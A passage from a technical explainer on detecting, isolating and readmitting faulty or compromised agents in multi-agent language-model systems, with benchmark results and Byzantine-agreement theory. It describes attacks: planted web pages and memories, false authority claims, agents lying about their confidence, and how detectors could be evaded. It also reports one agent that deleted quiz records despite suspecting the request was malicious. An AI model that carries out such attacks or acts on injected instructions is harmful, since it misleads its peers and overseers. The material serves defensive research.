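| Signed identity | Exposes an impostor without B's key; passes after a hijacked prompt or key theft | Passes | Passes |
| Input provenance | May reveal planted text; misses altered code and stolen keys | Inputs look clean | Inputs look clean |
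| Rerun without the suspicious input | Error disappears if that input caused it | Error persists, perhaps rarely | Lie persists if the reason for it remains |
| Rerun without a reason to lie | Depends on the attack | Error about as common as before | Lie becomes rarer |
| Activations (AcMAS) | Flags most planted prompts, tool outputs and memories | Untested | Untested |
| B's notes and other actions | Depends on the attack | Usually agree with B's claim | Often contradict B's claim |

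## Measuring how well language-model agents detect faulty peers

A detector's score depends on which faults researchers inject and what they let the observer see. A weak model that gets sums wrong is easier to cope with than an agent that lies. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested AcMAS only against planted text. The observer may see only the agents' messages, or every input and tool call as well.

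A test should also state what the attacker can do and whether the attacker knows how the detector works. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) lets its attacker see and do whatever a compromised agent could, but rules out forged messages and collusion between malicious agents.

Finally, an experiment can score agents on how many faulty peers they identify or only on whether their final answers are correct. If C and D outvote B's false report, A buys from the right supplier but may not learn that B is faulty. Most of the experiments below score final answers.

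### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tests whether a group of language models can settle on one number. Each honest agent starts with a random value between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents send one another a proposed value with a reason, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds only if all honest agents hold the same value and at least one of them started with it.

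Only 41.6% of 600 games without faulty agents succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded more often (46.6%) than groups of 16 (33.3%). Ordinary software would have succeeded every time, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest value proposed in the first round.

The researchers then added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones. Groups succeeded less often, mainly because the games ran out of time. They seldom stopped on an invalid result, so stalled orders would be a greater risk to the purchasing company than wrong ones. The faulty agents had to send everyone the same message, which made them weaker than Byzantine agents, and they followed only one strategy.

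Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of fault-free games when its prompt didn't mention faulty agents, but in only 59.1% when the prompt said there might be some. Both models tested are small by current standards, and stronger ones may do better. The game also doesn't measure detection, because no agent has to name a faulty peer.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that a group of seven agents stayed accurate with six of them "malicious", although the classical bound allows only two. In their method, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group outputs the answer with the highest average confidence. The method either asks the models how confident they are or estimates confidence from their activations, using a classifier trained to predict whether an answer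 is right.

With the activation version, the group's output was right on every question in every network layout. Stated confidence worked less well. When every agent could message every other, the output was right on 90% of mathematics problems but only 30% of safety questions.

The six "malicious" agents were only weaker models, for example six GPT-3.5-turbo agents alongside one GPT-4o-mini. They followed the protocol and did not lie about their confidence. In the mathematics test just mentioned, 70% of all first answers were right, so these six must have been right at least 65% of the time.

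Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per subject, and ten successes in ten questions are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. They chose questions that strong models tended to get right and weak ones wrong. In the activation tests, on average one agent in seven started with the right answer, so the method only had to find that agent.

The result is consistent with the 3f + 1 bound, which concerns whether correct agents are guaranteed to agree, even in the worst case. If six of seven agents are faulty, only one correct agent is left, so agreement among correct agents is trivial. The experiment therefore measured accuracy rather than agreement. In one layout, where all messages passed through a faulty agent, the group's output scored 100% even though only two of the seven agents, on average, ended up with the right answer.

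The type of question also matters, because A can check only some claims by reasoning. If six agents tell A that 12 boxes at €40 each cost €500, A can work out that they cost €480. If the agents instead say that a supplier has closed, A needs outside evidence or enough independent reports to outnumber the possible liars.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studies questions of the second type by giving each agent only part of the evidence. Honest groups could combine their parts and recover the facts, but a single deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence substantially reduced a group's success. Honest agents sometimes kept passing on the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Adding observers without evidence of their own made groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but left them uncertain rather than correct.

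### What happens when an agent lies about its confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* retests confidence weighting with an agent that gives wrong answers and always reports a confidence of 1.0. It also tests an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore stated confidence and judge the answers themselves:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
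2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores them with its own model.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the agents repeat the process for six rounds.

Here F is the maximum number of an agent's neighbours that may be faulty, which is 3 in the experiments. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak but honest ones, and one liar. The table shows how the agents' average accuracy changed when every agent could message every other agent.

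| Questions | Strong model | Confidence weighting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |

In another test, four agents running GPT-5.6-sol worked with three liars on problems from the contest HMMT. The four agents began with every answer right. After six rounds of discussion, their accuracy was 10% with confidence weighting and 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus. Self-Anchored Consensus limited the damage from discussion, but a majority vote before any discussion would have scored 100%, because four of the seven agents already had the right answer.

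It also requires many model calls. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice in each of six rounds, so seven agents need 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

More importantly, the liars used an attack aimed at confidence weighting. The new method ignores stated confidence, so false confidence scores could not affect it and the comparison was bound to favour it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one type of adversary. They also prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the score is only the agent's own judgment, so a persuasive wrong answer could still score higher than a correct one.

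### Honest agents with false information

A group can reach wrong answers even if no agent is deceptive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 10,278 misleading passages and showed them to agents running three open-weight models. Reading a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while an irrelevant one usually lowered it by at most 6.

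When one of three agents had read a false passage, debate protected the group no better than a majority vote among separate answers from agents that had read the same passages. The two uninformed agents outnumbered the misinformed one. Debate beat voting only when most agents were misinformed, raising accuracy by up to 24 points. A test of group discussion should therefore include a vote among agents with the same information, because otherwise the effect of voting may be mistaken for a benefit of discussion.

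Becker and colleagues recommend prompts that encourage scepticism as an easy first defence. A warning about faulty peers made agreement less likely in the number game, so a company that adds such prompts should also measure how many valid orders they block.

### Counting successful attacks

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 300 attacks on teams of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the details of their models. The attacks include malicious instructions in a user's request or a tool's output, false claims of authority, and agents with malicious prompts. The researchers tested the attacks on ten models and several team structures.

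Malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded in about 81% of cases in one setup, and false claims of authority succeeded in about 82% in another. With a central coordinator, a single Byzantine agent succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Colluding agents succeeded much less often, partly because an attack counted as a failure if only one of the colluders completed its task.

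Teams rarely refused harmful requests. In one case, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, then deleted them anyway. Tests should therefore score detection and action separately. TAMAS mainly records whether the harmful action happened and whether the team can complete harmless tasks. It doesn't score whether an agent correctly identified the attacker, so a team could do well by refusing harmful requests without knowing which member was faulty.

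### Naming the responsible agent and step

Research on failure attribution comes closer to measuring detection. A method is given the record of a failed run and must identify the responsible agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the best-known benchmark, Who&When.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with complete inputs, outputs and tool logs. Their best method that only read these records identified the faulty agent in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. Letting the method rerun parts of the task raised these figures to 66.7% and 33.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell to 17%. If A has only its peers' messages, it lacks roughly the same information.

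Newer models do better but still often miss the decisive step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 126 failed runs from Who&When. GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45% of them, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution is almost solved for runs with a single agent, so most of the remaining difficulty comes from having several agents.

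Part of the problem is that researchers define the decisive step differently. Suppose B misreads a web page, and E, which checks B's reports, misses the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake that ultimately causes the failure, which is B's misreading. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, which is E's missed check, because E could still have corrected B. A company that used the second definition to decide which agent to remove would remove E and keep B, which made the original error.

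A high score may also reflect how people labelled the data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. In three groups of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 11% had a step that made success impossible. For the rest, the label marked the point where the agent gave up. Tests should therefore report how much a method improves on such a rule.

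All these methods start from a run that has already failed, and they always identify some agent as faulty. A deployed agent first has to decide whether anything is wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

If a company has 1,000 agents and 1% of them are faulty, a detector that catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones will mostly raise false alarms. On average, it will flag 9 of the 10 faulty agents and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of about 59 alarms will be correct.

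In general, if p is the share of agents that are faulty, d is the share of faulty agents the detector catches, and a is the share of healthy agents it flags, then

P(faulty | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

This probability is called the detector's precision. In the example, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%.

| Faulty agents | Caught | Healthy agents flagged | Alarms per 1,000 agents | Precision |
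|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 58 | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 60 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 25% | 90% | 5% | 262 | 86% |

When faults are rare, catching every faulty agent barely improves precision, but reducing false alarms improves it a lot. The last row shows why laboratory results can mislead, because researchers often make a quarter or more of the agents faulty. *SAIGuard* (2026), for example, usually runs three attacks in a group of eight agents.

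In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025) test a detector that looks for unusual responses and message patterns. When they attacked one agent in four, between 8% and 22% of the agents the detector removed were healthy, depending on the questions. There were three healthy agents for each faulty one in that test, but there would be 99 at a fault rate of 1%. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, the ratio of false to correct removals would be 33 times as high, and between 75% and 90% of the removed agents would be healthy.

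Naagarajan and Streif report the same effect for their own detector, which compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, its precision was 25% when 5% of runs failed and 6% when 1% did. They conclude that the detector should be used to rank runs for people to review. It still did better than a language model asked whether a run had succeeded. That model classified 99% of runs as failures, and its stated probabilities were no better than chance.

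Some tests make detection easier by giving the detector the number of faulty agents, which it would not have in deployment. In *BARD-MARL*'s (2026) controlled experiments on detecting corrupted traffic-signal controllers, an assumed fault rate determines how many agents the detector flags.

Small systems have false alarms too. If A checks its six peers once per purchase and each healthy peer has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, A will wrongly flag at least one peer in 26% of purchases where all six are healthy. Such an alarm is only a suspicion. If A treated it as proof and added the flagged agent to X, its list of agents believed to be faulty, A would need fewer reports to conclude that another agent is faulty.

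A second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would confirm about eight of the nine correct alarms in the example and only two or three of the false ones, raising precision to 77%. The gain could be much smaller if the two detectors share a model or read the same log, because they may make the same mistakes.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can practise against a copy of it. Few of these experiments let the attacker do this, so readers have to judge the results by what an attacker would need to change to evade the detector.

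| Method or result | Likely to survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by stated confidence | No | One liar that always reports 1.0 can defeat it |
| Weighting by confidence read from activations | Doubtful | The attacker may control the machine that reports them |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Partly | It helps if agents can check answers, but persuasive wrong answers are untested |
| Flagging unusual text or message patterns | Doubtful | The attacker can imitate normal traffic |
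| High success rates of simple attacks | Yes | An attacker who adapts can still use the simple attack |
| Signed messages that contradict each other | Yes | Knowing the rule does not help the attacker forge a signature |

The last row refers to the protocol checks described earlier, which an attacker can avoid only by not sending contradictory messages. The row above it applies only to the models tested, since newer models may resist attacks that worked on older ones.

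Detectors of unusual text can fail even without an attacker. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often a detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where 50% is chance. When they changed the model that played the customer, a text-based detector's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.7%. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) notes that most defences for multi-agent systems assume fixed conditions, although both attacks and healthy agents' behaviour change.

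A malicious agent can also get a benign one to carry out the harmful action, as *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* describes. If a hijacked B persuades A to order from an expensive supplier, a detector that checks only who placed the order will flag A instead of B.

### A test the company could run

The purchasing company can test its own detector in a copy of the system where G cannot make real payments.

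1. **List the faults and the attacker's powers.** The list should include honest mistakes, false closure reports, invented receipts, missing replies and different stories told to different peers. It should also include two agents failing together, since f is 2.
2. **Inject the faults into realistic runs.** Zhao and colleagues require that each injected fault match a documented type of failure, that the altered runs otherwise resemble clean ones, and that people confirm the fault is real. No simple rule should be able to find the fault from traces of the injection, and the labels must not come from the detector under test. These conditions are hard to meet. In one of their own datasets, a rule that looked only at the order of a list found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a single error.
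3. **Hold back some types of fault.** If the engineers tune the detector on false closure reports and invented receipts, they should test it on equivocation and slow replies as well. They should also test it on legitimate work it has not seen, such as a new product category.
4. **Set the threshold on clean runs, then measure false alarms on other clean runs.** The share of faulty runs in the test can be high, as long as the engineers recalculate precision for the fault rate they expect in use.
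5. **Compare the detector with simple rules.** These could include flagging the longest runs, always blaming the last agent to act, and taking a majority vote.
6. **Let a separate team attack the detector.** The team should get a copy of it and many attempts, and the engineers should report these results separately from the rest.

The number of injected faults limits how precisely the test can measure the detection rate. If the detector catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%.

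The engineers should also measure how long detection takes. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes between where a fault starts, when it becomes active, when the record first shows a deviation, and when symptoms appear. For instance, an attacker might alter a web page on Monday, B might read it on Tuesday and report a closure on Wednesday, and A might overpay on Thursday. A detector that reads only messages cannot raise the alarm before Wednesday. The most useful measure is how often the alarm comes before G pays.

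Early detection is difficult. Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a run, and on the full run. On customer-service tasks, no detector met their standard for a useful warning, even with the full run. On programming tasks, one detector met it after 25% of the run, but a simple model based only on the run's size did better.

Finally, the company should put a price on each kind of error. Suppose a missed fault costs €2,000 and a person can investigate an alarm for €20. Without a detector, the ten faulty agents in the earlier example would cost €20,000. With it, 58 investigations and one missed fault would cost about €3,200, so the detector is worth having even though most of its alarms are false. If every alarm instead shut an agent down automatically, and each wrongful shutdown cost €500, the false alarms and the missed fault would cost about €26,750, which is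 more than the faults would cost without a detector.

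## Acting together on a suspicion and readmitting a repaired agent

Shutting down a healthy agent wastes money, but shutting down a faulty one can also go wrong if only some of the other agents act. Suppose A has good evidence against B and wants E to take over B's supplier searches. G accepts prices only from the agent that holds this job. If either A or G switches to E before the other, G rejects orders from A because they rest on prices from an agent G doesn't accept. A and G therefore want to switch at exactly the same moment, but their channel may lose messages.

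### Why no protocol guarantees a simultaneous cut-off

Halpern and Moses analyze this as the coordinated attack problem, the puzzle of two loyal generals mentioned earlier. The generals win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan to attack until a messenger gets through, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

Suppose A sends G the message "switch at noon" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A can't risk switching. G sends a receipt but doesn't know whether the receipt arrived, and A won't switch without it. A can confirm the receipt, but then A doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived.

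The general proof counts the messages that arrive before the switch:

1. **No messages.** G has not heard of the plan, so it does not switch, and A must not switch alone.
2. **One more message.** Suppose k messages are never enough, but in some run A and G switch after k + 1. In another run, everything is the same until the channel loses the last message. Its sender has the same local history in both runs, so it switches in both. Since neither agent ever switches alone, the other one switches too, after only k messages. This contradicts the assumption that k are never enough.

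Therefore, if a protocol never lets one agent switch without the other, neither agent ever switches. Both agents are correct in this proof, and the result holds even in runs where every message arrives.

Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge. If E φ means that everyone in a group knows φ, then φ is common knowledge when

C φ = E φ ∧ E E φ ∧ E E E φ ∧ …

A and G can switch simultaneously only if they have every one of these infinitely many levels of knowledge. If A switches in one run, it switches in every run that fits its record. A never switches alone, so G switches in all of those runs too, and A therefore knows that G is switching. The same reasoning applies to G, so whenever both switch, both know it. Since this holds in every run, both also know that both know it, and the argument repeats at every level.

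Each message that arrives adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that when a channel may lose messages, a fact is common knowledge only if it would have been common knowledge at the same time without any messages. A and G can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock if they share a clock, but they cannot make a new plan common knowledge by discussing it. The theorem also covers channels that deliver every message but have no limit on delay. In such systems, the arrival of a message can never be common knowledge, according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*.

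A limit on delay is not enough by itself. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and A sends G an undated message. A must wait one second to know that G has it. G doesn't know which delay occurred, so it must wait another second after the message arrives to know that A knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, so the agents never reach all of them.

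A shared clock solves this problem. If A's message states when A sent it, and everyone knows that messages arrive within a second, the message is common knowledge one second after that time. Real clocks differ slightly, but if they stay within 50 milliseconds of one another, the agents can all stop accepting B's messages within that margin by each stopping at 12:05 on its own clock. This fails in an asynchronous system, because the instruction to stop might arrive after 12:05.

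A and G can also settle for a high probability of acting together. If A sends five copies of a message and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. This figure is far too optimistic if a single outage can block every copy.

If the channel might permanently stop delivering messages, nothing can guarantee even that G will eventually follow A. That guarantee requires a channel on which a message is eventually delivered if the sender keeps resending it.

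### Firing Rebels with Relay

On such a channel, the correct agents can guarantee that either all of them act or none does, though not at the same time. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021) call this problem Firing Rebels with Relay. An agent may observe an event called START and may perform an action called FIRE. In the purchasing system, START can mean that an agent has received a message showing that B is faulty, such as an offer without a price. FIRE can mean that an agent stops accepting B's messages. A solution must meet three conditions:

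- **Correctness:** once 2f + 1 agents (five, with f = 2) have learned that some correct agent observed START, every correct agent must eventually perform FIRE.
- **Unforgeability:** if a correct agent performs FIRE, START occurred at a correct agent. Nobody cuts B off unless a correct agent has really caught it.
- **Relay:** if one correct agent performs FIRE, all correct agents eventually do.

If agents could fail only by crashing, each one could cut B off as soon as it detected a fault in B or heard that another agent had, and then tell the rest. With Byzantine faults, a single agent could get B removed under that rule by falsely reporting a fault.

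Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, give a protocol that tolerates liars. It counts disjoint report chains, as A did when it combined accusations. With f = 2, it works like this:

1. An agent sends START to everyone if it has caught B itself or has received START through three disjoint chains (f + 1).
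2. An agent cuts B off and sends FIRE to everyone if it has START through five disjoint chains (2f + 1), counting its own.
3. An agent also cuts B off and sends FIRE if it has received FIRE through three disjoint chains (f + 1).

Agents keep resending these messages. Unforgeability holds because two faulty agents can spoil only two chains, so the first correct agent to send START must have caught B on its own.

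Relay is easiest to see if every agent can message every other. If A acts on five START reports, at least three came from correct agents. Those reports eventually reach all the correct agents, which then send START too. At least five of the seven agents are correct, so every correct agent eventually counts five reports and acts. This step needs n − f ≥ 2f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. The FIRE messages make the protocol work in networks with fewer connections.

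Suppose B and F are faulty, and A, C and D have each caught B. These three send START, and E and G join them after receiving three reports. All five correct agents then count five reports and cut B off, whatever F does.

If only A and C have caught B, no other agent has enough reports to join unless F adds one. If F sends START to E alone, E joins, and E's message gives D and G their third report. F can therefore decide whether the group acts, but it can't make some correct agents act while the rest never do.

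Rincon Galeana and Schmid also prove that no protocol can solve the problem if the network stays well connected only for a limited time. Faulty agents could wait until the connections were about to fail, then send a few correct agents enough reports to make them act, and the other correct agents would never find out.

### What an agent must believe before it acts

Because of Relay, A needs to believe more than that a correct agent has caught B. It is still not enough if A also believes that every other correct agent will eventually believe this, as Fruzsa and colleagues show using three agents of which at most one is faulty.

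In an example with agents C, D and F, F is faulty. C and D both observe START and tell everyone. F falsely tells D that it observed START too, but tells C nothing. D now has three reports, counting its own, and expects every correct agent to receive at least two of them, which is enough to convince an agent. C has only its own observation and D's report, and it can't rule out that D is faulty and never told F, in which case F would have just one report. So under the proposed rule, D acts but C never does.

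The agents need what Fruzsa and colleagues call eventual common hope. It holds for φ if every agent, as long as it remains correct, will at some time believe both φ and that eventual common hope of φ holds. In symbols, with ◇ for "eventually",

C^◇H φ ↔ ◇H_j (φ ∧ C^◇H φ) for every agent j

where H_j is the hope operator from earlier. The definition refers to itself in order to include every level at once. "Eventual" allows the agents to reach this state at different times. "Hope" limits the requirement to correct agents, since A cannot predict what a faulty F will believe.

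Fruzsa and colleagues prove that an agent may act only if it believes both that START occurred at a correct agent and that there is eventual common hope of this. If agents act whenever they believe both, Unforgeability and Relay hold. With at least 3f + 1 agents, Correctness makes the first level of eventual common hope sufficient. If every agent that stays correct will eventually believe that a correct agent has caught B, at least 2f + 1 agents will believe it, so all correct agents will act. The software can therefore count reports instead of checking endless levels of belief.

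### While only some agents have acted

In an asynchronous system, there is no limit on how long D may keep accepting B's messages after A has stopped. Halpern and Moses describe a similar "window of vulnerability" in databases whose sites record a transaction at different times.

During this period, B might tell D that a supplier has closed, and D might pass the claim on to A. A can discard it if B appears in the report chain. G needs a stricter rule because it handles money. After a single START report, G could hold any payment that relies on B until the group decides or a person reviews the payment. A faulty agent could use this rule to delay payments, but not to remove B.

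The company can also have A and G switch at different times. G first starts accepting E's prices as well as B's and tells A. A then switches to E and tells G, and only then does G stop accepting B's prices. If a message gets lost, the handover takes longer but no valid order fails. Until the handover is complete, G should require a second source for any price from B.

### Matching the response to the evidence

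Most responses to a suspicion don't need a group decision. They differ in how much evidence they need and how much harm they do if B is correct.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the claim | Any suspicion, such as one detector alarm | A duplicate check |
| Ask for a second source | Any suspicion, or a claim too important to rest on one agent | A short delay |
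| Limit permissions | Repeated alarms, a missed deadline or an unsigned accusation | Someone else must approve B's work |
| Quarantine | Belief that B is faulty, from a message no correct agent could send or from f + 1 disjoint accusations | B's work stops until a review |
| Revoke credentials | Signed proof of a fault, or strong evidence that someone has copied B's key | B needs a new key, and every agent must learn it |

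A can take the first two steps alone. Quarantine means that agents stop accepting B's messages, while B's log and memory stay intact for the investigation. If all correct agents have to quarantine B, they must meet the thresholds of Firing Rebels with Relay.

When the evidence is statistical, the company can compare expected costs. In the earlier example, a missed fault cost €2,000, an investigation €20 and a wrongful shutdown €500. If p is the probability that B is faulty, an investigation is worthwhile when 2,000p > 20, or p > 1%. An automatic shutdown is better than doing nothing only when 2,000p > 500(1 − p), or p > 20%. The detector's alarms were correct 15% of the time, so one alarm justifies an investigation but not a shutdown.

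A second, independent alarm raised the probability that B is faulty to 77%. The expected cost of a wrongful shutdown is then 0.23 × €500, or €115, so an investigation is still cheaper if B can do no harm in the meantime. Limiting B's permissions first makes such harm less likely.

### Removing a correct agent with false accusations

Suppose C and D are faulty and both claim that B, which is correct, sent them an offer without a price. The other agents receive START through only two disjoint chains, so nobody joins the accusation. If an attacker has also hijacked F, there are three accusers, and all the correct agents will cut B off. The same could happen if E misread one of B's offers and became the third accuser. The software around each agent should therefore send START only after a mechanical check has failed.

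Removing B would also make the next attack easier. Six agents would remain, two of them faulty, but 3f + 1 requires seven agents to tolerate two faults. If B had really been faulty, at most one of the remaining six would be, and four agents would be enough.

Signed evidence prevents this attack. The protocol can require every accusation to include either one message signed by B that proves the fault or two messages signed by B that contradict each other. C can't produce such proof against a correct B without B's key. If C signs an accusation without valid proof, it breaks the protocol, and the signed accusation is evidence against C.

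With signed proof, one correct witness is enough, because every agent that receives the proof can verify B's fault for itself. A should not take permanent action on the proof before passing it on, because A might then fail while the channel loses its messages. If the limit f = 2 holds and A waits until two other agents confirm that they have the proof, at least one of the three will stay correct and can keep resending it.

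Signatures cannot settle an accusation that an agent stayed silent, because a lost message would look the same. The company should therefore not count a missing reply as START unless it can rely on firm time limits. An attacker can also make an accusation against B true, for example by planting a web page that causes B to break a rule. Cutting B off is then justified, but so is repairing and readmitting it.

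### How an agent's status changes from faulty to correct

Outvoting a faulty agent limits the harm it does but leaves it faulty. If faults accumulate until more than f agents are faulty, the guarantees no longer hold. Engineers of critical systems therefore also detect, isolate and repair faulty agents. The 2024 logic by van Ditmarsch and colleagues describes what such a repair changes.

In this logic, the designer gives each agent a formula, and the agent is correct after the update exactly where its formula was true before. To repair B without harming it if it is healthy, the formula can be

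B was already correct, or the repair condition held.

An agent can sometimes know that it is faulty, so the repair condition could be that B knows this about itself. The condition cannot be that A knows B is faulty, because no agent can know this about a peer, but it can refer to what other agents believe. With f = 2, the condition could be that at least three agents believe B is faulty, which by the f + 1 rule means that B is faulty. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that at most f − 1 agents are faulty after such a repair, so at most one in this case.

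After a repair, what the agents know depends on whether the repair was public. In one of the paper's two-agent examples, a public repair makes it common knowledge that the repaired agent is correct. After a private repair, the repaired agent may know that it is correct while its peer doesn't know whether any repair took place.

These conclusions hold, despite their apparent conflict with the result that no agent can know it is correct, because the examples include only runs in which the repair works and describe the moment just after it. If the designer adds a run in which the repair fails, or in which B falsely believes it was repaired, B no longer knows that it is correct. The other agents shouldn't rely on B's announcement that it is working again, since a faulty B could send the same message. They need evidence from whoever carried out the repair, such as a signed maintenance record and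 an attestation of the new software.

### Why restarting an agent is not enough

A repaired agent also needs a local state consistent with what the rest of the system has done. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat restoring that state as a separate change, called state recovery, which alters the facts in the agent's record as well as its status.

Their example is a protocol for sending data packets over an unreliable channel. The sender labels packets alternately 0 and 1, and the receiver stores the label it expects next. If a fault flips this stored bit, sender and receiver can wait for each other forever, even if both then follow the protocol. The receiver therefore keeps a second bit that should always be the opposite of the first. If the two are equal, the receiver detects the fault and sets the first bit to the opposite of the second. The example assumes that the second bit is reliable.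 If the fault had flipped that bit instead, the repair would corrupt a correct value.

For a language-model agent, the record includes its long-term memory. Suppose a web page has planted the false note "this supplier has closed" in B's memory. The engineers restart B with approved software and a new key, but keep the memory. B then reads the note and reports that the supplier has closed. The rule of f + 1 confirmations assumes that a correct agent's reports are true, but B's report is false even though B is following its protocol.

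Restoring a backup helps only if the backup is older than the fault. If B read the page on Tuesday and the engineers noticed the fault on Thursday, Wednesday's backup contains the note too. They need Monday's backup and must then replace the legitimate work B has done since Monday. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues list several recovery techniques, including returning to a saved state, replaying logged messages and adopting a version of the state that a majority of agents agree on.

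Each technique can restore the poisoned data. Replaying the log would reintroduce the malicious page unless the engineers remove it first. A majority vote fails if B has already told the other agents that the supplier has closed and they have stored the claim. The engineers should therefore use provenance labels and report chains to search all seven agents for every entry that came from the page or passed through B after Tuesday.

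Restoring too little can also cause trouble. If B forgets that it signed a result for search 41, it may sign a different one, and the two signatures would prove the repaired agent faulty. B therefore needs its list of completed searches, which the other agents can reconstruct from the results it signed.

### Letting the agent back in

The earlier theorems assume that a faulty agent stays faulty, so an old message accusing B can still count. After a repair, B may no longer be faulty, but agents may still be resending START and FIRE. To prevent old messages from removing B again, each installation of B should have its own number and key, and each accusation should name the installation it concerns.

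Firing Rebels with Relay has no action that undoes FIRE. To readmit B, the agents can run the protocol again, with START meaning "B's new installation has passed my checks" and FIRE meaning "accept messages signed with its new key". With f = 2, two faulty agents can't get B readmitted by themselves, and if B has passed the checks of three correct agents, all the correct agents will eventually accept it.

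The checks should include the page or input that caused the original fault and ordinary tasks with known answers. As with the reruns described earlier, about 300 tasks without an error would make the company 95% confident that B's error rate on similar tasks is below 1%. B could still have a hidden fault that the tests never trigger, so it should start with limited permissions. For a while, the other agents should also compare B's reports with their own without counting B's reports as confirmations.
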